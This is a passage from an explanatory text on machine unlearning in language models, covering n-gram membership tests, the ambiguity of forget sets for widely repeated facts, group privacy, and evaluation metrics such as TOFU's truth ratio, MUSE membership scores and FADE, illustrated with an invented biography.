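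Whether a passage is "in" the training data depends on the test used. A common method uses *n-grams*, which are runs of n tokens. If words count as tokens, "Ilona Derzsi was born in Budapest" contains two 5-grams, "Ilona Derzsi was born in" and "Derzsi was born in Budapest". Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a passage is a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in it. With n = 50, a 50-token passage counts only if the dataset contains an exact copy of it. This test would miss the bookshop's version of Derzsi's biography if it changed one word in each passage.

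Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with shorter runs. Their filter deleted any 50-token stretch of the training data that shared a single n-gram with the passages to be removed. The middle column of the table can be calculated from this rule, because a copy escapes the filter only if every run of n tokens in it contains a change.

| Length of shared run that triggers deletion | Fewest changed tokens that let a 50-token copy escape | Share of training text deleted |
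|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1 | 0.05% |
| 20 tokens | 2 | 0.6% |
| 10 tokens | 5 | 1.6% |
| 5 tokens | 10 | 31% |

With the strictest filter, the retrained model completed only about 1 percent of the deleted passages, but the filter removed nearly a third of the training data. The 151,598 passages contain up to 7 million different runs of five tokens, and many of those are ordinary phrases that appear in unrelated documents. Using the same filter to delete Derzsi's biography would also delete text about other people born in Budapest.

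Near-copies explain most of what survived the weaker filters. Liu and colleagues picked a few surviving passages at random and searched the original training data for similar text. They found near-copies of every one, each different enough to escape the filter. Some of their published examples are standard definitions that many websites repeat, such as that dyslexia "is a specific learning disability that is neurological in origin".

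Other word-for-word matches come from templates. A genealogy website has pages that ask where a particular family comes from, and the retrained model correctly continued the one for the Irish McSweeneys with "What is the Irish McSweeney family crest and coat of arms?" It didn't need that page, because the surname was in the prompt and pages about other families supplied the rest. Another prompt is the title of a slide presentation, including the presenter's name and the date, and the continuation repeats all of it as the start of a transcript. A presenter who saw her name in such a match might well think the model had memorized her slides.

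The filter also deleted only the matching text from each document. Deleting a whole biography would remove more context, so the 40 percent figure might be lower if whole documents were deleted.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment as one of ten in a single training run. Their model had about 1.5 billion weights and trained on 210 billion tokens, about six times as many as Liu and colleagues used. It completed 74.4 percent of the test passages exactly, although it had never trained on an exact copy of any of them. A larger collection probably contains more near-copies, which could explain the higher figure. The figure also depends heavily on which passages the researchers test, so it isn't a general rate for web text.

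By the strict definition, a correct unlearned model should complete these passages too. So tests for leftover wording, like the one in DUSK, need a reference as much as tests of facts do, unless the retained documents share no wording with the deleted one. A copyright holder who gets 25 tokens of her article back from the model would conclude that it trained on the article. She would be technically wrong if the words came from a near-copy on another site, but she may have just as much reason to object to the copy. If her request covers the article in any form, the near-copies belong in the forget set, and the developer has to find them before retraining or unlearning can remove their influence.

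Liu and colleagues warn that because even a retrained model can produce deleted text, a developer who needs a passage never to appear can't rely on unlearning alone. Filtering the training data more broadly also has limits. Many of the passages that a model could still complete even after the 5-gram filter were sequences such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue because it has learned how to count.

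## Why is there no single reference for a widely repeated fact?

Ilona Derzsi's first request named one biography, so it was clear which text the never-trained model had to go without. Suppose that she has since become well known, that dozens of documents mention her birthplace, and that she now asks the developer to make the model forget where she was born. This request doesn't come with a list of documents. One can argue from four premises that it has no single never-trained model:

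1. The expression Train(D \ F) picks out a reference only once F is a definite part of the training data.
2. A request to forget a person or a fact names no such part.
3. Several different parts would fit the request.
4. Models trained without these different parts answer differently.

If all four are true, the question "Has the model forgotten her birthplace?" has no answer until someone chooses F.

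One could resist the first premise by imagining a different world instead of a different dataset. The reference would then be a model trained on whatever people would have written if Derzsi's birthplace had never become public. But nobody knows what they would have written. A journalist who couldn't write "the Budapest-born novelist" might have written something else about her, or nothing. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) makes a more workable comparison, between training on the original data and training on a copy where a mask replaces each secret text. The festival programme would then lose one phrase and keep the rest. This shows that F can consist of passages rather than whole documents, but someone still has to list the passages, so the premise holds.

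The second premise is true of many requests but not all. A publisher who withdraws an archive can provide a list of the files, but a person who wants to be removed from a model usually can't. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) consider someone who asks for images of herself to be removed from a training set. Her request could mean deleting only the pictures that show her alone, also deleting family photos with other people in them, or even deleting photos where she is in the background.

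### Four forget sets for one birthplace

The other two premises are easier to test on an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 documents in the collection name Derzsi. Fifty of them, including her own page, state that she was born in Budapest. Two others say only that she was born at the Szent Anna clinic, and 30 documents that never mention her give the clinic's address in Budapest. The developer could delete

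- her own page (1 document),
- every document that states her birthplace (50),
- every document that names her (200), or
- every document from which her birthplace follows, alone or together with others (50 + 2 + 30 = 82).

The four never-trained models' answers depend on further assumptions, also invented. Each document that states the birthplace gives the model a 10 percent chance of recalling it, independently of the others. A model with only her name to go on guesses "Budapest" 20 percent of the time. A model that has also trained on reviews of her novels and articles about her student years in Budapest guesses it 40 percent of the time. If all the clinic documents remain, the model infers the birthplace from them 30 percent of the time and otherwise guesses.

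| Documents removed | Number | Model answers "Budapest" | What else the model may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 0 | over 99% | Nothing |
| Her own page | 1 | over 99% | Details found only on that page |
| All that state her birthplace | 50 | 58% | The other contents of those documents, such as the rest of the festival programme |
| All that name her | 200 | 20% | Her books and prizes, and facts about other writers in the same documents |
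| All from which it follows | 82 | 40% | The other contents of the 50 documents, and the location of the clinic |

Now suppose that an unlearned model answers "Budapest" 40 percent of the time. Whether that rate is right depends on which documents the reference model was trained without. It exactly matches the rate of the model trained without the 82 documents. It is higher than the rate of the model trained without any document that names her, so by that reference the unlearned model still shows the influence of deleted text. It is lower than the rate of the model trained without the 50 documents that state the fact, so by that reference the unlearned model has forgotten too much.

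The developer can't avoid the choice by taking the largest set, because no set contains all the others. Deleting every document that names Derzsi leaves the 30 clinic documents, while deleting everything from which her birthplace follows leaves 148 documents about her. Combining the two deletions gives a fifth set of 230 documents.

Different forget sets can still lead to the same answer. Once no document names Derzsi, nothing connects her to the clinic, so deleting the 30 clinic documents as well would leave the answer at about 20 percent. The fourth premise thus holds for only some pairs of forget sets. The third premise fails when only one document mentions a person and nothing else bears on the fact, because all four sets then contain only that document. Maini and colleagues expect deletion requests to concern only rare documents like this one. For such a person, the never-trained model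 is as well defined as the training procedure, but the problem grows with the number of documents.

### What removing one document shows

The "over 99 percent" in the table comes from a simple formula. If each of k documents gives the model a chance r of recalling a fact, and the documents act independently, the model fails to recall it only when all k of them fail. Therefore

recall = 1 − (1 − r)^k.

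With r = 0.1 and k = 50 documents, recall is 0.995. Removing one document lowers recall by r(1 − r)^(k−1), or about 0.0006, while removing all 50 lowers it by 0.995.

| Documents removed | Documents left | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 49 | 99.4% |
| 25 | 25 | 92.8% |
| 40 | 10 | 65.1% |
| 45 | 5 | 41.0% |
| 49 | 1 | 10.0% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose each of the 50 publishers asks the developer to remove its own document. The developer could truthfully tell each publisher that its document had almost no influence on the answer, but the model would lose the fact if all 50 documents were removed. The 50 separate effects add up to only 0.029, about 3 percent of the effect of removing all the documents together.

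Tests of unlearning have the same problem. When the forget set is a single page, the full model and the never-trained model both answer "Budapest" more than 99 percent of the time, so a method that did nothing would pass. A developer who tries to remove every copy risks missing some, and finding 45 of the 50 documents still leaves recall at 41 percent.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of single documents on real text. They defined the counterfactual memorization of a document x as

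mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x,

where the score is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. The second average is the score of never-trained models for x. For each of three collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A news story about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Notices about new share options, which a website produces from a template, scored about 0.04, because models could predict them almost as well from the website's other notices.

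About 38,000 of the news documents had at least one near-copy in the collection. Among these, counterfactual memorization tended to fall as the number of near-copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. In contrast, measures of how much training text a model reproduces rise with repetition. So removing a single document can have the least effect on the passages a model reproduces most readily.

Even this score depends on what else the models train on. In the Derzsi illustration, removing one document from the full collection lowers recall by 0.0006. If the models trained on random quarters of the collection, as Zhang and colleagues' models did, each of the other 49 documents would be present only a quarter of the time. The average effect of one document would then be 0.1 × 0.975^49, or 0.029, which is about 50 times as large.

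The experiment is also old. Its models had about 112 million weights and were trained for 60 passes over their data, whereas current models are far larger and are usually trained for few passes. The effect of near-copies follows from the definition, so it should also hold for current models, but the scores may differ.

### Accuracy and the number of documents

Real models don't follow the formula closely. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, a document counted if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25 percent of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with about 10,000.

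A value of r near 0.03 would match the first of these figures, but the formula would then predict recall above 99 percent with only 200 documents. Recall rises more slowly than that partly because many "relevant" documents don't contain the answer. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent had enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent had some useful information. The formula also doesn't account for copying between documents, and some questions are harder than others.

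The slower curve strengthens the case against single-document tests. It rises about 30 points over three tenfold increases, or roughly 10 points for each. At that rate, deleting half of the relevant documents would lower it by about 3 points, and deleting one of 10,000 would have no measurable effect.

Kandpal and colleagues checked in two ways whether models do worse on rare facts because few documents mention them or because the questions are harder. First, people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while the models did worst on them. Second, they trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web text, then deleted every document relevant to 100 questions from each band of document counts and trained a new model on what was left. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many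 relevant documents, but barely changed on questions that had only a few, since the first model already got most of those wrong.

The second model is close to a real never-trained model for a set of facts, where the forget set is every document that states one of them. Deleting that set for just these few bands of trivia questions removed about 30 percent of C4, much of it presumably text that answered none of the questions. The new model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, so some of its lower accuracy may come from being a weaker model overall, but that can't easily explain why accuracy fell so much more on questions with many documents.

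The randomized Hubble experiments of 2025 found an effect in the same direction, but their repeated biographies were identical copies. A model might learn Derzsi's birthplace faster or slower from 50 pages that different people wrote in their own words than from 50 copies of one page.

### Private facts in other people's documents

A person's private facts often appear in other people's documents. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) give examples in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* In one, Alice texts her friend Bob about her divorce. If a developer deletes all of Alice's messages, Bob's reply still mentions the divorce. Even deleting their whole conversation leaves another one, in which Bob tells Charlie the news. A search for messages to or from Alice won't find that conversation, because she isn't part of it. In another example, an employee of the energy company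 Enron sets up insurance by emailing the social security number of his wife, who never worked there.

Brown and colleagues apply this argument to differential privacy. Its guarantee is useful to Alice only if her secret is in one record, but a secret that people discuss isn't confined to one record. Group privacy extends the guarantee to several records, but the protection weakens quickly as the number of records grows.

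Suppose the guarantee for one document is ε = 0.5 and 20 documents contain Derzsi's street address. Removing one document can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.6, so removing all 20 can change it by a factor of up to e^(0.5 × 20) = e^10, or about 22,000. If a model trained without any of the 20 would give her address once in 100,000 answers, the full model could give it up to 22 times in 100. Had only one document contained the address, the limit would be 1.6 times in 100,000. If the guarantee also has an allowance δ, the allowance grows by a factor of about 34,000 for 20 documents, so a δ of one in a million becomes 3.4 percent.

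These are worst cases, and a real model may leak far less. But to give the 20 documents together the protection that ε = 0.5 gives to one, the developer would have to train with ε = 0.025 per document, which normally means adding much more noise and getting a worse model. The developer would also have to know before training that there are 20 documents. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* states a precise group guarantee for secret texts that occur in up to k training examples, but only someone who can list those texts can use it.

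Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people wrote for full public use. This would keep Alice's messages out of the data, but it wouldn't help Derzsi, whose birthplace is in programmes and reviews written for the public.

### Facts that no document states

The clinic documents in the Derzsi example are one case of a wider class. Cooper and colleagues distinguish *observed information*, which is in the training data, from *latent information*, which no document contains but a model can derive from patterns in the data. If one document says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, then the fact that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday is latent information. Cooper and colleagues say that retraining, the field's "gold standard", "does not directly apply" to latent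 information, because a developer can only remove documents from a dataset, and no document states the latent fact.

Retraining still gives a definite result here. If the developer deletes either the sentence about the party or the sentence about Susan's home, the new model can't place Carlos in Philadelphia. But the first deletion produces a never-trained model that lacks Carlos's plans, and the second produces one that lacks Susan's address. A request to forget where Carlos will be on Thursday gives no reason to prefer either model. When a fact can be inferred in more ways, as in the family data of Wu and colleagues, there are more such models to choose from.

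A model can sometimes infer facts about a person without training on any document about them. Cooper and colleagues imagine a developer who deletes everything about one woman and retrains the model. A user then gives the model her address and demographic details and asks about her health. The model may answer correctly from what it has learned about similar people. Deleting only her records leaves this inference possible, but deleting the records of everyone like her would remove data that nobody asked to delete. Fictional characters raise the same problem. To make a model forget Spider-Man, a developer could delete the copyrighted images but leave photos of people in Halloween costumes, or could also delete everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue. The paper's 2025 NeurIPS version concludes that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control what a model does.

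Maini and colleagues raised a similar doubt about forgetting a former president, but set it aside, partly because removing public figures from a model is less urgent. For a president, each of the four boundaries gives a strange result. Deleting one biography changes nothing, while deleting every document that names the president removes much of several years' political news. A history that lists the predecessor and the successor would still leave an obvious gap.

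### How people draw the boundary in practice

Of the ways developers and researchers have chosen a forget set, the broadest is to filter a whole topic out of the data before training, so that nobody has to trace particular facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering pretraining data as a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The paper includes instructions for a language model to rewrite a scientific document as a lecture, or as a multiple-choice exam on details that are probably unique to that document. These rewrites keep the facts but little of the wording, so a search for copies would miss them, but a topic filter might catch them. A model trained on filtered data is a never-trained model by construction, and its forget set is whatever the filter removed. That set includes harmless documents removed by mistake and lacks relevant ones that the filter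 missed.

A narrower approach is to search the data for the thing the requester named. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested this with songs and books in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing her lyrics names a song rather than a set of documents, and the lyrics may be almost anywhere in the data. The researchers found text matching "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one part of a model's training data. Across the collections they searched, the matching documents included a code file, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a sandwich review and a site that offers the lines as relationship advice. Copies can also spread fast. One song came out on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 contained some of its 50-word passages at least 10,000 times.

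About a fifth of one recent song by The Weeknd matches text in a collection that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A request to forget the song could reasonably include the collection's copies of the poem or leave them out.

Jha and colleagues then tried to make six models forget 50 works each, using the same unlearning method but different forget sets. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned the exact next 100 a probability of at least one in a thousand. The table gives the average reduction in extractable passages.

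| How they chose the forget set | Reduction for the 50 works | Reduction for works to be kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Keyword search of text from a later training stage | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact matches in text from that later stage | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% |

Searching removed too little, and it hurt the other works slightly more than the chosen ones. Using the test passages directly worked on the chosen works but destroyed most of the others too. The unlearning method also mattered. On the three models where the researchers varied it, the forget sets from the first keyword search gave a reduction of 10.5 percent with one method and 98.2 percent with another, but the second method cut the works to be kept by 83.5 percent. Jha and colleagues wanted to stop word-for-word copying while preserving facts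 about the songs. Their results show how hard it is to turn a request into a useful forget set, but because they didn't train a reference without the 50 works, the results don't measure how far any of the models ended up from retraining.

When the training data is unavailable, the remaining option is to get the facts from the model. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, had a model trained on TOFU write questions about an author, answer them, and keep the answers that it consistently confirmed. The resulting 20 question-answer pairs became the forget set. After unlearning with one version of the NPO method, the model scored 0.09 on TOFU's test of similarity to a never-trained model, compared with 0.53 when the forget set was the 20 true pairs. A higher score means that the two models are harder to tell apart. Gradually replacing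 the generated pairs with true ones improved the score for most methods, so the gap came at least partly from facts that the generated questions had missed.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested what happens when the list is too short or too long. They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors, then requested the removal of only five per author. After gradient ascent, the average probability of the correct answer fell from about 1.0 to 0.31 for the requested facts, to 0.62 for the five facts left out of the request, and to 0.66 for facts about unrelated authors. Removing half of what the model had learned about a person therefore affected the other half barely more than it affected facts about unrelated people. When the request also included five facts per author that the model had never been trained on, it did more damage to what the model had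 learned, and the probability for unrelated authors fell to 0.41.

Their remedy is to question the model more thoroughly. The model first generates statements about a person, and GPT-4o splits them into single facts. The procedure then asks follow-up questions, such as the publication year of a book the model has mentioned, and drops answers that the model contradicts when asked again. In a test on TOFU, facts the model had never trained on still made up 54 percent of the resulting forget set by the researchers' own diagnostic, compared with 68 and 91 percent for simpler ways of questioning the model. Their "gold standard" is unlearning with the true forget set rather than a model retrained without it, so matching it is a weaker achievement than the name suggests.

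Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the interview doesn't establish which document taught the model a fact, and that a false statement stays in the forget set if the model repeats it consistently. This is sensible if the aim is to stop disclosures, but the forget set then describes the model's behaviour rather than its training data, and no retraining corresponds to it. If a model had never trained on any text about Derzsi but guessed "Budapest" every time, that guess would be in its forget set.

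### Is the request vague, or the definition?

A defender of the never-trained standard can accept all of this and reply that the problem is with the request rather than the standard. Each specific forget set F determines one distribution over models, Train(D \ F), however often the data repeats a fact. The strict definition that Yoon, Jun and No defend takes F as given and isn't meant to interpret what people want. If Derzsi's request fits four forget sets, it has four possible meanings, each with its own reference.

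The reply is correct about the mathematics, and it usefully shifts attention to why someone wants the deletion, which often narrows the choice of forget set. If Derzsi objects that the developer used her page without permission, the forget set is her page. Cooper and colleagues note that a complaint about consent may not depend on whether the model can still infer things about her from text the developer was entitled to use. If she wants nobody to learn her birthplace from the model, none of the four sets is enough, because even the model trained without any document that names her outputs "Budapest" one time in five. She would need a rule about outputs. Cooper and colleagues compare such a rule with a 2019 ruling on Google by the EU's Court of Justice, which required the company to keep certain information out of its search results in the relevant countries but not necessarily to delete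 the underlying data.

But a forget set is harder to assemble than to describe. If it is defined as "every document that states her birthplace", someone must decide whether to include a review that calls her "a daughter of Budapest", and the search may miss a Finnish translation. Each such decision or omission changes F, and the last few can matter most because recall falls slowly at first and then steeply as documents are removed. In the illustration with 50 documents, a search that misses five of them leaves recall at 41 percent. A model retrained without the other 45 would be a good reference for removing those documents, but a poor one for the request to forget her birthplace.

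## How is a model compared with a reference that varies between training runs?

Even with an exact list of documents to remove, a developer who retrains twice with different random seeds (the numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples) gets two different models. One might output Szeged as Ilona Derzsi's birthplace, and the other Pécs. An unlearned model doesn't have to match either output, because each retrained model is one draw from Train(R). A fair comparison therefore has to separate ordinary variation between training runs from traces of the deleted text.

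### How much the references disagree

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared reference models on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the retained authors three times with different seeds. They asked the first model for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, a fact that none of the three had trained on, and calculated how likely each model was to give the same answers. The table shows five of the first model's ten likeliest answers, with the published log-likelihoods converted to probabilities.

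| Invented profession | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional videographer | 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Respected dermatologist in Taipei | 15% | 41% | 18% |
| Professional massage therapist | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Dietitian | 3% | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| Professional photographer | 2% | 1% | 3% |

All three models give "dermatologist" a high probability, but model A is about 180 times as likely as model C to answer "videographer". The table exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because it lists only answers that A favoured. Cho and colleagues emphasize the similarity between the models. In another example, A's most likely name for a forgotten author from Taipei was the invented "Mingyu Zhang", and the other two models also gave that name a high probability. Comparing single answers could therefore make two references look unrelated, even though their probabilities overlap a good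 deal.

These models also started from the same pretrained weights. Two models that went through separate pretraining runs would probably differ more.

### The truth ratio

Maini and colleagues took this variation into account when they designed TOFU's test. They decided against comparing the probability of the correct answer directly, because two reference models with different seeds can give it different probabilities. They use a *truth ratio* instead, which compares false answers with the true one within the same model:

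truth ratio = (average of P(false answer)^(1/length)) / P(paraphrased true answer)^(1/length).

Each probability is conditional on the question, and length is the number of tokens in the answer. Raising a probability to the power 1/length gives a typical probability per token, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage. The average covers five false answers. For a question about the genre of an author called Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrased true answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the false answers replaces the genre with "Romance". GPT-4 wrote both the paraphrased and the false answers. The test uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning can inflate the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

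Suppose, with invented figures, that the paraphrased answer has ten tokens and a probability of 0.0001. Its per-token score is the tenth root of that probability, about 0.40. If the five false answers score 0.36, 0.34, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28 per token, their average is 0.32, and the truth ratio is 0.32/0.40 = 0.80. Even a ratio this close to 1 makes the true answer about nine times as likely as a typical false one over ten tokens, since 0.8^10 is about 0.11. A ratio above 1 would mean that the false answers score higher on average than the true one.

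Each forgotten question gives one truth ratio for the unlearned model and one for the reference. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two sets of ratios. Let F(x) be the share of a model's ratios that are at or below x. The test finds the value of x at which the two models' shares differ most:

D = max |F_unlearned(x) − F_reference(x)|.

With n questions, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level if D is greater than about 1.36 · √(2/n).

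| Forget set | Questions | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of authors | 40 | 0.30 |
| 5% of authors | 200 | 0.14 |
| 10% of authors | 400 | 0.10 |

The test also gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls the p-value "forget quality", and many papers report its logarithm, where the best score is zero. Maini and colleagues compared the full model with the reference on the 400 questions of the largest forget set and got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹, so the test easily detects a model that has forgotten nothing.

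### What the p-value can hide

A high p-value means only that the test failed to detect a difference. Suppose an unlearned model matches the reference on 28 of the 40 questions in the smallest forget set but still strongly favours the true answer on the other 12. The largest gap is then 12/40 = 0.30, just under the threshold, so the model passes despite retaining almost a third of the material. With 400 questions, it could pass while retaining 38 answers, which could be nearly everything about two of the 20 authors.

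Scores from different forget sets aren't comparable, because the p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the gap, D. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400. The test also ignores which ratio belongs to which question. If an unlearned model swapped the reference's ratios for the questions about Derzsi's birthplace and birthday, and matched the reference on every other question, D would still be zero.

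The result also depends on the wording of the true answer. Cho and colleagues applied gradient ascent, using the smallest forget set, to a model trained on all the authors. With paraphrased answers, the logarithm of the p-value improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still answered word for word that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. With the original answers instead, the score fell to −31.05, because gradient ascent had made the paraphrases look forgotten while leaving the original sentences almost intact.

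This example is weaker evidence against the test than Cho and colleagues suggest. A score of −5.03 is still far below the 5 percent threshold, so the test did detect a difference, and it would be a mistake to treat an improved score as a pass. The paper describes the scores as base-10 logarithms, but 40 questions cannot produce a value below about −23. The published −31.05 may be a natural logarithm or come from a different calculation.

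A broken model can also get a high score. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that writes gibberish may give true and false answers similarly low probabilities, and its ratios may then resemble the reference's. They therefore report forget quality together with a measure of how useful the model still is, but a broken model can score well on both. Cho and colleagues tested Inverted Hinge Loss, an unlearning method that three of them had helped to develop, on the largest forget set. The resulting model came close to the best possible forget quality and remained useful by TOFU's measure, yet it answered the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father by repeating the word "the". Some broken models do fail the forget quality test, such as a model with random weights that Maini and colleagues tried, which got a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹.

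A low p-value doesn't prove that a model still remembers the forgotten data, either. Maini and colleagues compared the reference with the original pretrained model, which had never trained on any TOFU author. The p-value was 0.003 with 400 questions and 0.165 with 40. The larger test detected a real difference between the models, but that difference arose because only the reference had learned about the retained authors.

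### Comparing traces of the documents

The truth ratio covers facts that someone has turned into questions, while a membership test checks for traces of the document itself. It measures how predictable a text is to the model, assuming that training text is usually more predictable than new text. In MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter novels, Lee and colleagues use such a test to compare the forgotten texts with held-out texts, which no model in the experiment has trained on.

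Their measure of predictability, Min-K% Prob, concentrates on the least likely tokens in a text. Pick one forgotten text and one held-out text at random. In MUSE, the AUC is the chance that the forgotten text is the less predictable of the two. It is close to 0 for the full model on the news articles, and 0.47 for the reference, or about what guessing would give. The relative membership score compares the unlearned model with the reference:

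score = 100% · (AUC_unlearned − AUC_reference) / AUC_reference.

A strongly negative score means that the forgotten articles are still too predictable. A strongly positive score means that they are less predictable than articles the model never trained on, which could reveal that someone tried to delete them. On the news articles, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set scored −96, so by this measure it removed almost nothing. Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set scored +108, close to the maximum of +113.

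Plain gradient ascent came closest to zero, at +5.2, although it had wrecked the model. If all text is about equally unpredictable to a model, a membership test has little to detect. Like forget quality, this score needs a separate check that the model still works.

Jeung and colleagues use the same formula in DUSK, the benchmark of invented professors, with a newer version of the predictability measure. They accept scores between −5 and +5 percent, and none of the nine methods they tested was in that range. RMU scored −98.6 and the task vector method +193.8.

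The second figure, +193.8, is possible only if the reference's AUC is 0.34 or less, because an AUC can't be greater than 1. That is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the overlap between DUSK's documents has a large effect on this test even for a model that never trained on the removed document.

The membership score takes fairly little compute. It needs one reference, some held-out texts and the probabilities that each model assigns to existing text, so no new answers have to be generated. Its main requirement is that the held-out texts resemble the forgotten ones. Lee and colleagues note that a difference between the two sets of texts can move even the reference's AUC away from 0.5. Dividing by the reference's AUC only partly corrects for this.

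### Comparing the answers that models generate

The truth ratio and the membership score do not examine the answers that a model generates. A test that does can still miss information if it takes only one answer to each question. *Leak@k*, by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, found that many models that appear to have forgotten something under greedy decoding output it again when answers are sampled at random. Its measure is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers contains the information. This probability also has to be compared with a reference, because a never-trained model that guesses "Budapest" 20 percent of the time will give that answer at least once in ten samples 89 percent of the time.

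Cho and colleagues compare all the answers that two models are likely to give, whether correct or not. Their measure, called FADE, takes samples from each model and checks how likely the other model is to produce them. In symbols, with P_ref and P_un for the probabilities that the reference and the unlearned model give to an answer,

FADE = average of log(P_ref/P_un) over answers from the reference + average of log(P_un/P_ref) over answers from the unlearned model.

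FADE is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it has no upper limit. The next table gives an invented case in which a leakage rate would not show the difference between the models.

| Answer about Derzsi's birthplace | Reference | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Budapest" | 20% | 20% |
| "Szeged" | 70% | 10% |
| "I don't know" | 10% | 70% |

Both models name the correct city equally often, so "Budapest" contributes nothing to the first average. "Szeged" contributes 0.7 · log 7 and abstention contributes −0.1 · log 7, for a total of 0.6 · log 7, or about 1.17. The second average is the same by symmetry, so FADE is about 2.3.

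On TOFU, Cho and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from each model. None of the five unlearning methods they tested brought FADE down to its value between two reference models. FADE increased as unlearning went on with plain gradient ascent and with a version that also trains on the retain set.

On the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, for example, the three references gave "a professional videographer" probabilities from 0.2 to 30 percent. A model unlearned with DPO, a method that trains it to prefer refusals, gave that answer a probability of less than one in a million, far outside the variation between seeds. The DPO model mostly refused to answer or named civil engineering, which was not among model A's ten most likely answers and is presumably the profession that unlearning was meant to remove.

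FADE doesn't show what caused a difference. Remembering a deleted fact, writing gibberish and refusing politely can all produce a high value. Unusual phrasing can too, because FADE scores whole sentences, and a model may be very unlikely to begin an answer with "My understanding is that", whatever comes next. Random sampling also affects values near zero. Estimates can come out negative, so Cho and colleagues take the absolute value of each average, which makes very small distances look slightly larger.

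This comparison also takes more computation than the truth ratio. For the 400 questions of the largest forget set, the two models together have to generate 80,000 answers, and each model has to score the other's answers. Someone outside the company would also need the models' probabilities, which the company may not provide.

### Comparing hundreds of models

All of these methods can be run with one unlearned model and one reference. But the formal definition of unlearning concerns the distributions that the unlearning and retraining procedures produce, which take many models to estimate.

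*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Nearly 1,200 teams wrote methods to make a small image classifier, which guesses people's ages, forget some of the photographs in its training data. The organizers ran each method 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models.

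They made the comparison separately for each forgotten photograph. Every model gives the photograph's correct age group a certain confidence, so there are 512 confidence values from unlearned models and 512 from retrained ones. The organizers then looked for the simple rule that best told the two groups apart, such as "unlearned if the confidence is above 0.8". If FPR is the share of unlearned models that the rule takes for retrained ones, and FNR is the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones, the estimate of ε is

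ε = max{log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)}.

This is the ε of approximate unlearning, which limits how much likelier an outcome can be under one procedure than under the other. For example, if a rule misclassifies 10 percent of the unlearned models and 20 percent of the retrained ones, and δ is zero, then ε is log(0.8/0.1), about 2.1.

Some of the rules use two thresholds and check for values between them. These rules detect unlearning methods whose results vary too little, even when the average is right. For example, a method might answer "Szeged" on every run when retrained models vary between several towns. Comparing two individual models could not reveal this fault.

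The most common measure in earlier work was the difference in average accuracy on the forgotten data between the unlearned and retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues found that several methods that scored similarly on this measure scored very differently when the models were compared photograph by photograph.

*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) also compares the distribution of unlearned models' predictions with that of retrained models' predictions. It reports both the average and the 95th percentile of the distances, because an average over many easy examples can obscure a few that were handled badly.

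The obvious drawback is the number of models that must be trained. In the most careful version of their analysis, Triantafillou and colleagues repeated the comparison 20 times, each time with 1,024 new retrained models and 1,024 new original ones, for a total of 20,480 of each. Reusing the same 1,024 of each gave similar scores and rankings. The competition itself trained even fewer by starting every unlearning run from the same original model, but this underestimated one of the leading methods, probably because that method adds no randomness of its own.

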